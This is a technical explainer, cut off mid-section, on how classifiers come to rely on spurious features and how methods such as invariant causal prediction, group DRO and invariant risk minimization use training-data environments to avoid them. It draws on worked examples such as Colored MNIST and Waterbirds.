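# Learning predictors that ignore spurious features by partitioning the training data

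## Spurious features, environments and how failure is measured

In supervised learning, an algorithm uses examples that people have labelled, such as photographs with the animal's name or X-rays with a diagnosis, to produce a model, which is a function that assigns labels to new inputs. The model can use any feature, or property of the input, that helps predict the label in those examples. Some features are spurious, meaning that they predict the label well in the training data but fail when someone uses the model elsewhere. Since 2019, researchers have developed methods that try to remove spurious features by dividing the training data into subsets and comparing them. If a feature's correlation with the label differs between subsets, the feature may be spurious. Some methods need data that already comes in subsets, such as records from several hospitals, while others use an algorithm to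 find the subsets.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The field's standard example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a model is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts. A neural network can reach a low error on these pictures by checking whether the ground is green or beige, but it will then misclassify a cow on a sandy beach. The example is based on a real observation from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in an alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

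The network in the story did exactly what its training asked for. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the smallest average loss over all n training examples pooled together:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (x_i, y_i))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x_i for an input, y_i for its label, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A low average loss on the training data carries over to new data if both come from the same distribution. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies one common kind, subpopulation shift, in which the same sorts of examples appear in different proportions. For example, the training data may include some cows on beaches, but a user in a coastal country sees a larger share of them.

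Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because the moon drives both. A model that predicts tides from moonlight would probably keep working, even though the correlation is spurious in this sense. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By this definition, the correlation between cows and green pasture is spurious, but the one between tides and moonlight is not.

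Bell and Wang found that very few machine-learning papers rely on a formal causal definition at all. Researchers judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. Generalization is the criterion that matters for partitioning methods, since a comparison between datasets can test it. The opposite of a spurious feature is then an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the data come from. (Some papers say "unstable" and "stable" for the same pair.)

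### Environments and the worst-case risk

An environment is a subset of data that comes from one distribution, such as the records of one hospital or the photographs from one country. Arjovsky and colleagues use the cow example again to show why environments help. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% do in another's, grass predicts "cow" strongly in both countries, but the difference in strength is evidence that the correlation depends on who took the pictures and where.

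A classifier's error can rise sharply when its real environment changes. Beery and colleagues' paper is mostly about camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to photograph animals. Each location has its own vegetation, lighting and camera type. The team trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on 15 classes of animal. It misclassified 19.06% of test images from those ten locations and 41.04% from nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations.

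In a more worrying case, which Bell and Wang retell, Zech and colleagues trained a network in a 2018 study to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. The placement varies slightly between hospitals, so the token indicated which hospital an X-ray came from, and therefore the local rate of disease.

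Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a worst-case problem. They want the model f that minimizes

R_OOD(f) = max over e ∈ E_all of R_e(f), where R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X_e), Y_e)]

Here e is an environment, X_e and Y_e are the inputs and labels that occur in it, and the risk R_e(f) is the expected loss of f in that environment. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution". E_all is the set of all environments in which the model might have to work, including hypothetical ones; the paper's extreme example is an environment with the Sun switched off. The maximum means that a model is judged by its risk in the environment where it performs worst.

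No one can compute this maximum, because the training data cover only a few members of E_all. Every method in this area therefore assumes some link between the training environments and the unseen ones, usually that a relation which stays stable across varied training environments will hold in the others too. This idea comes partly from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) searched for causes among the models whose accuracy stays the same across experimental settings. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) applied the idea to neural networks.

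### Colored MNIST

Papers on this topic often use two artificial datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues built one of them, Colored MNIST, in three steps from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that the model must predict.
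3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment.

The noise added in the second step prevents shape from predicting the label with more than 75% accuracy. Colour predicts the label more accurately during training but is misleading at test time.

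| Rule for predicting the label | Training environment A | Training environment B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% correct | 90% correct | 10% correct |
| Go by shape | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% correct |

The shape of a green 7 gives label 1 a probability of 75% in every environment, or odds of 3 to 1. In environment B, green multiplies the odds of label 0 by 9, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 for label 0. In environment A, green multiplies them by only 4, so the combined odds are 4 to 3 for label 0. In the test environment, green instead multiplies the odds of label 1 by 9, which makes the combined odds 27 to 1 for label 1. The best prediction for the same image therefore depends on its environment, unless the model ignores colour.

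As intended, ERM learned to rely on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues' network reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network reached 73.0% on the test with greyscale images, so it could learn to use shape.

The table also shows why the worst case has to range over more than the training data. The colour rule's worst training error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so minimizing the worst training error would select colour. Shape wins only when the reversed environment is included, where its error is 25% and colour's is 90%, and the training data contain no such environment. They do contain a hint that colour is unreliable, because the colour rule's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between the training environments.

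### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the other dataset, Waterbirds, out of photographs. They cut birds out of a collection of bird pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list how the 4,795 training images divide:

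| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these images (95%) correctly and misclassify the other 240.

Each cell of the table is a group, the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. A group contains a single label, whereas an environment normally contains all of them, so one can measure how well a feature predicts the label within an environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses the two terms interchangeably.

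Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The corresponding training objective is the largest of the groups' average losses, which group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes directly in place of the overall average loss. Group DRO needs group annotations, which are labels for each example's group. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a low worst-group loss also protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses and can never exceed the largest of them. It gives no guarantee for a background that is absent from the training set, which R_OOD would include.

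With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but had learned nothing from those 56 that carried over reliably to new ones.

A method's gain over ERM on Waterbirds depends heavily on which ERM baseline is used. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 6.7% when the same team stopped training after a single pass through the data, 21.3% when they strongly penalized large parameters, and 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's baseline. Average accuracies are also not directly comparable, because the two teams weight the test results differently. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues reweight the results to match the skewed training set, in which landbirds on land make up 73%, while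 Roder and Schweighofer count each test image once and get 93.6%.

The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, has the same even split as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues say that a typical application would not have such a balanced validation set, since it is normally drawn from the same skewed data as the training set.

The problem persists in much larger models. Roder and Schweighofer also tested general-purpose models on Waterbirds without any further training. CLIP, which matches images to text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% even though the prompt told it to ignore the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, likewise find that the image encoders of such models remain vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. Both teams propose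 methods that exceed 90% worst-group accuracy with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in the training data. These methods separate the object from its background, so they assume someone already knows that the background is the spurious feature. Partitioning methods are meant for cases where nobody has identified the spurious feature.

### What shuffling hides and a partition shows

MNIST itself shows how mixing data can erase environments. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced its digits back to the people who wrote them. The digits came from a collection whose training set was written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and whose much harder test set was written by 500 high school students. MNIST's creators wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they put digits from both groups in each. Machine-learning practitioners shuffle data for the same reason, and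 shuffling makes the usual guarantees for ERM apply. But it also discards the record of who wrote each digit, which could be used to check whether a pattern holds for both groups.

Partitioning aims to recover the information lost when environments are pooled. When the two training environments of Colored MNIST are pooled in equal parts, colour agrees with the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%, so colour looks like the better feature, with no sign that it is unreliable. When the environments are separated again, colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one and 90% in the other, while shape stays at 75% in both. A random division would not help, because each half would have the same 85% and 75% agreement as the pooled data. The division has to follow something that changes the spurious correlation. Creager and colleagues used an algorithm to recover such a division on Waterbirds,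 a step known as environment inference. One of their inferred environments holds mostly birds on their usual background and the other mostly birds on the wrong one, so a rule based on background that works in the first fails in the second.

A partition can also make the wrong feature look spurious. Suppose someone divides the pooled Colored MNIST images by whether the shape agrees with the label. Shape is then always right in one subset and always wrong in the other, while colour scores 85% in both, so comparing the subsets makes shape look spurious. For some purposes that would be correct. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, observe that which feature is spurious depends on the task. Colour should be discarded when the task is to name the digit, and shape when it is to name the colour, even though the images and the correlation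 between colour and shape are the same. An algorithm that sees only inputs and labels may have no way to tell which feature its user wants, and *ZIN* (2022) derives conditions under which additional information about the examples can resolve the ambiguity.

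## Why standard training relies on spurious features

ERM can learn a spurious feature for different reasons in different datasets. In Colored MNIST, colour is the best predictor of the label in the pooled training data, so a network that minimizes the training loss well should use it. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, yet networks still learn to use the background. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain this, which partly overlap and sometimes conflict.

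### When the spurious feature is the better predictor

In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. One can compare the two by their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a feature is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

shape: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

Colour and shape err independently, so the best predictor on the training data adds their log-odds when they indicate the same label and subtracts them when they conflict. In a conflict, colour's log-odds are larger by about 0.64, which gives colour's label a probability of 65%. Shape therefore affects the predictor's confidence but never changes its predicted label, which always follows colour. When the correlation reverses, the predictor's accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network came fairly close to this,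 with 17.1% accuracy after the reversal.

| | Share of training images | Colour is right (training) | Share of test images | Colour is right (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape point to the same label | 67.5% | 94% | 30% | 25% |
| Colour and shape conflict | 32.5% | 65% | 70% | 4% |

A better optimizer or more data of the same kind would only bring a network closer to this predictor. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) analyses two binary features, measuring each by its correlation with the label (twice its accuracy, minus one). Li shows that a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights follows the spurious feature once that feature's average training correlation exceeds the invariant feature's. In Colored MNIST, the correlations are 0.70 for colour and 0.50 for digit shape. Li also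 considers a learner that picks whichever feature makes fewer training errors, and derives a formula for its chance of picking the spurious one. For a difference of 0.20, that chance is better than 99% after 1,000 examples.

Whether relying on colour does harm depends on where the model is used. In a new environment, the colour rule's extra error over the shape rule is half the difference between shape's correlation with the label and colour's. In the test environment these correlations are 0.50 and −0.80, so the extra error is (0.50 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.65, the difference between 75% and 10% accuracy. In an environment where colour still agreed with 80% of labels, the colour rule would do better than the shape rule.

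### When the invariant feature would be enough

ERM has poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though the best predictor for the training distribution ignores the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call problems like this "perception tasks", because the invariant feature determines the label. The best predictor for the training distribution is then also the best for any other mix of backgrounds, which suggests that ERM should work. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one of two fictional students similarly concludes that ERM has great chances of succeeding when people assign the labels by looking at the inputs.

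The correlation in the training data does not by itself explain why standard training relies on spurious features. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) reduced the problem to two numbers per example: an invariant feature equal to the label, +1 or −1, and a spurious feature of +B or −B whose sign agrees with the label with probability p. All the data then lie on four points, like cows and camels on grass and sand. For any p below 1, the linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin gives the spurious feature no weight. Li proves that a classifier with a penalty on large weights gives the spurious feature some weight, but always less than the invariant one, so it makes no errors in any environment. Since standard training does rely on spurious features in real datasets, those datasets must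 differ from the four points in some way that causes this reliance.

### Simplicity bias

Features differ in complexity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use the feature fully. A linear feature needs one, since a single threshold separates the classes. A "5-slab" feature, along which the classes alternate over five intervals, needs four. They built datasets from such features and shuffled one feature at a time across the test examples. If accuracy fell to 50%, the network had depended on that feature.

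The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when a dataset contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to predict every label. The same happened with images. In the team's MNIST-CIFAR dataset, each input is a handwritten 0 stacked with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 stacked with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly, and randomly swapping the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

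In another experiment, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while the 7-slab features allowed 100%. The networks still reached only about 95% on test data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100%, so they had enough data and capacity. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift.

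Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs. One input is a linear feature, one is a 3-slab feature and the rest are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear input are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that the spurious features in real photographs are the simple ones. A later paper, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), also complicates the MNIST-CIFAR result. It uses a spectral analysis that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks generally do attend to the photographs. A network may therefore contain information from the photographs even if its final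 output makes little use of it. This matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they can work only if the earlier layers have learned the invariant feature.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the labels once the model is known. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, but it is described only once, while the savings on labels grow with every example. If the complex feature takes K extra bits and saves s bits per example, it gives a shorter total description after K/s examples. The theory therefore predicts that more data can move a network from a simple spurious feature to a complex invariant one. If the complex feature is itself unreliable, the theory predicts that limiting the data helps instead.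 Networks behaved as predicted on the paper's partly artificial benchmark. It is less clear that the theory covers Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature, where the networks had enough data to learn the slabs but did not.

The optimizer also contributes to this reliance. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with spectral methods such as Muon on two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, strongest first, whereas the spectral methods learn them all at the same speed. But gradient descent is probably not the only cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which optimizers that use no gradients also found simple solutions, perhaps because such solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters.

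### Gradient starvation

Simplicity may explain which feature a network learns first, but not why it doesn't go on to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki et al., 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

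With labels of +1 and −1, an example's margin m is its label times the network's output, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength with which the example pulls on the parameters is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

This is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is near zero, and 0.007 when m reaches 5. Once an easy feature has given an example a margin of 5, the example has about 1/75 of its initial influence on the network's updates, so the network learns little else from it.

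Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the team moved the crescents slightly, so that a line could just pass between them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

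Formally, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's response to j at the end of training. The team proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a linear approximation of a very wide network. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* objects that the proof does not show gradients shrinking during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) tracks a two-layer network throughout training. The label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which no linear rule can compute, and a linear spurious feature correlates with the label. The spurious feature competes with the exclusive-or and eventually suppresses it.

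If gradient starvation causes the reliance on spurious features, limiting the margins should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. They tested it on CelebA, a set of 162,000 celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2% with spectral decoupling. Group DRO, which needs group annotations, reached 87.8%. The team had to tune four settings for this variant of the penalty.

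The penalty also gave 68.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, but this result is harder to interpret. By the log-odds calculation, a network that has learned both colour and shape as well as possible should still go by colour, so starvation cannot explain the reliance on colour there. The penalized network had also learned colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, the same as ERM. It was less confident about colour, which let shape outweigh it. The team chose the penalty's settings using the test environment, and it acknowledges that such access cannot be assumed in general.

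### Two kinds of skew

Nagarajan and colleagues found in their experiments that ERM can fail even without simplicity bias or gradient starvation. They considered only tasks in which the invariant feature predicts every label and the spurious feature takes just two values, independently of everything but the label. Even on these tasks, they found two ways a linear classifier can fail.

One cause is geometric. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs), the weights needed grew with the training set, presumably because larger sets contain harder examples. The spurious feature disagrees with the label in only a minority of examples,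 so small weights on the invariant features are enough to classify them. The classifier with the smallest weights overall therefore uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and the invariant features to classify the minority.

Let r be the size of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight w in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

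1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

For r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then reduces an example's margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies any example that had a margin of 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces w to zero. The four-point dataset has r = 1 because its minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset.

The other problem is statistical, and it affects even the four points if training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples contribute equally to the gradient, so the initial update to the spurious weight is proportional to pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B. Later steps remove this weight, but slowly, because the gradients shrink as the examples become well classified. The spurious feature's contribution to the output, relative to the invariant feature's, falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the relative contribution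 reached at t = 1,000 would require training until about t = 1,000,000.

To test the effect of statistical skew separately from geometric skew, researchers took a balanced dataset and copied its majority examples until they outnumbered the minority examples by ten to one, which left the geometry unchanged. Neural networks trained on the copied data nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. By the same logic, copying minority examples to balance a dataset can correct the statistical skew but not the geometric one.

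### Memorizing the minority

That limitation shows up in large networks. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave every group the same total weight in the training loss and varied the model's size. A model is overparameterized when it has far more parameters than it needs to fit the training set perfectly.

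| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error improved with size. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by counting the examples a model must memorize, or fit using their individual noise. Suppose the invariant feature is noisier than the spurious one. A large model that uses the spurious feature needs to memorize only the minority examples, and the squared size of its weights grows with their number. A model that uses the invariant feature must memorize a fixed fraction of all examples, so the squared size of its weights grows with the whole dataset. When the minority is small enough, the spurious solution has the smaller weights, so training arrives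 at it. Reweighting the examples makes no difference, because a linear model that can fit every example converges to the same maximum-margin classifier however the examples are weighted.

The theorem shows that worst-group error can be at least 2/3 for a sufficiently large model and below 1/4 for a small one, though it assumes the minority makes up no more than one example in 2,001. In simulations with a 10% minority, the error was about 55% for the large model and about 28.5% for the small one.

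If this explanation is right, discarding majority examples should work better than reweighting, because it reduces how much a model using the invariant feature has to memorize. Discarding them did work better. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error (11.1%) was no worse than that of the best small model trained on all the data (11.3%).

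### Cross-entropy and the margin

Puli and colleagues argue that the loss function causes models to rely on spurious features, and that excess parameters are not necessary for this to happen. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input equals the label. The spurious feature is ten times larger and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs are noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the correlation was reversed. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy was no better than chance.

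Because the spurious input is ten times larger than the perfect one, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. The classifier must still fit the minority of examples that the spurious input gets wrong, and it can use the noise inputs to do so. A weight vector built from the noise in those examples raises their margins in proportion to the number of inputs d, but changes the margins of the other examples only in proportion to √d. The team proves that if the minority is small and the spurious input large enough, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious input than on the perfect one.

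Cross-entropy leads to this classifier because the loss keeps falling as margins grow, whether or not the margins are equal. Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear model with fewer inputs than examples gives every example the same margin, it must use the perfect input alone. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold. On several vision and language tasks, these losses matched or beat more compute-intensive methods that train two models in succession.

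A result for a different loss, squared error in linear regression, supports their emphasis. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) measures reliance on, say, a blue background by replacing the boat in front of it with an unrelated object and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, this reliance is zero on average. Adding a penalty creates reliance, and the penalty that minimizes error on data from the training distribution is in the range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. Someone who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a model that uses the background. Overparameterization has the same effect as a larger penalty.

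This seems to contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who found that stronger regularization improved worst-group error in large models, but they had upweighted the minority groups. If regularization prevents such a model from memorizing the minority examples, the model must use the invariant feature to avoid a high loss on those groups. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, nothing compensates for the small number of minority examples.

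### Large pretrained models

Most of these proofs concern linear models or networks with one hidden layer, so they do not establish how models trained on web-scale data behave. Measurements so far suggest that size alone does not remove the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 publicly available models from 16 families, trained on 24 datasets in total, and found that larger models still relied on spurious features. *SPELUNKA* (2026) adds that it is still hard to identify which spurious correlations such a model has learned, because existing methods search for subsets on which a model fails at a defined classification task.

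These tests do not show which mechanism is responsible. A vision-language model may rely on backgrounds because they helped to predict captions in its training data, as colour helps to predict labels in Colored MNIST, or because it learned to use them even though the object alone would have been enough to predict the caption. More data could help in the second case, if Kasetty and colleagues are right, but not in the first.

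### What a network learns early and what it memorizes late

The most useful consequence for methods that search for a partition is that networks often learn the spurious feature early and fit the minority examples late. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the spurious feature is learned faster at first if its strength, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the strength of the invariant feature. This product closely resembles the initial push of (2p − 1)B in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis. A reference model stopped early will then tend to misclassify the minority examples, which gives an algorithm a way to find them without group annotations.

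*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also finds that spurious features have an early advantage, but concludes that the outcome depends on the noise in training. In its model, gradient descent on the full dataset ends up relying on the spurious feature, while stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, ends up relying on the invariant one. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusive-or model, where stochastic gradient descent suppresses the invariant feature.

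By the end of training, the loss is near zero on all groups and no longer distinguishes them, but memorization may leave other traces. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small set of neurons strongly affects a network's accuracy on minority training examples but barely affects its accuracy on the majority. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred the Waterbirds training images and recorded which of a fully trained network's predictions changed. About 70% changed in each minority group, against 7.3% for landbirds on land and 3.5% for waterbirds on water. Because the majority is so much larger, it still accounted for 293 of the 462 images whose predictions changed. These results come from one run on one dataset.

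## Invariant risk minimization and the use of labelled environments, 2016 to 2020

After one algorithm partitions the training data, a second must learn a predictor from the partition. Researchers first developed this second kind of algorithm for data with environment labels. The earliest, invariant causal prediction, came from statistics. IRM applied its central idea to neural networks, while group DRO and V-REx use simpler objectives for related goals.

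### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose that a target variable Y, such as the activity of one gene, depends directly on a few other variables. If someone disturbs variables other than Y, the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same. Peters and colleagues use this property to search for the causes. In their linear version, Y satisfies the same equation in every environment e:

Y_e = μ + X_e·γ + ε_e

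Here μ is a constant, X_e is the vector of all candidate variables, and γ is the vector of their coefficients, which are zero for every variable outside the set of causes S*. The noise ε_e is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment, but the distribution of X_e can change in any way between environments.

The faster of the paper's two procedures has three steps:

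1. For each set of candidate variables, regress Y on that set, using the data from all environments together.
2. Test whether the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in every environment. Reject the set if they do not.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every set that passed the test.

The third step protects against false discoveries. The test has at most, say, a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting S*. If S* passes, any variable that appears in every passing set must also be in S*. The method therefore has at least a 95% chance of selecting only true causes.

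The method may also identify no direct causes of Y. This always happens with a single environment, because the empty set of variables then passes the invariance test. More varied environments rule out more sets. Given enough data, one sufficient condition for identifying all the direct causes is that, for each variable other than Y, some experiment sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean.

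In simulations with 100 kinds of random linear model, the method named a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as designed. The error rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more. The method's caution limited how often it recovered the exact set of causes. It was the best at this in 23 of the 100 settings, while a competitor called LiNGAM was the best in 54.

The method is practical only for small problems, because the number of sets to search doubles with every added variable. On yeast data with 6,170 genes, the team first narrowed the candidates to ten per target gene and then tested only sets of up to three. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) notes that methods of this kind also depend on the diversity of their training datasets and cannot correct for a shift that never appears in them. Images are a further difficulty because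 their variables are pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels cause the label.

Peters and colleagues also considered artificially splitting data that has no environments. Their guarantee still holds if the split is based on a variable that Y does not influence, such as one that precedes Y in time, because the relationship between Y and its causes is then the same in every part. The guarantee does not cover splits that depend on Y, such as the division of Colored MNIST that made shape look spurious. Many later methods nevertheless split the data by a model's errors, which depend on Y.

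### A cause, an effect and two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues explain IRM with an example that has three variables:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y with a linear regression on X1, which is a cause of Y, X2, which is an effect of Y, or both. The value of σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficients depend on which variables the regression uses.

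| Variables in the regression | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is also by far the least accurate of the three. Its mean squared error equals σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the regression on both variables has an error below 1. A learner that minimizes training error will therefore rely on X2, and a new environment may change X2 arbitrarily. If X2 is fixed at a million, the prediction will be wrong by more than 900,000.

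Invariant causal prediction also fails on the example, because it assumes that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. The residuals of the regression on X1 have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects X1, the true cause.

One might hope that training for the worst environment would help. To see why it does not, write the predictor as a·X1 + b·X2. Its mean squared error is

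R(a, b) = σ²·[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

This never decreases as σ² grows, so the environment with σ² = 20 is always the worst. Worst-case training therefore returns the regression for that environment alone, in which X2 has a weight of 0.952. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives X2 a weight of 0.938. Every other weighting of the two environments gives X2 a weight between 0.909 and 0.952, whereas in the invariant predictor X2 has a weight of zero.

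Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under technical conditions, the solution of worst-case training is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted sum of the training risks. This holds even after subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk to keep noisy environments from dominating. In the example, worst-case training gives predictors that work for σ² between 10 and 20, while the invariant predictor works for all values of σ².

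In a neural network, a stationary point need not be a minimum. In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-point dataset where worst-case training reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every reweighting of the points gives 1.0. Worst-case training is therefore not always equivalent to ERM with different weights. It still fails in the three-variable example, where the loss is convex, so every stationary point is a minimum and this difference does not arise.

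### The IRM objective

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from those features. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, w minimizes R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′

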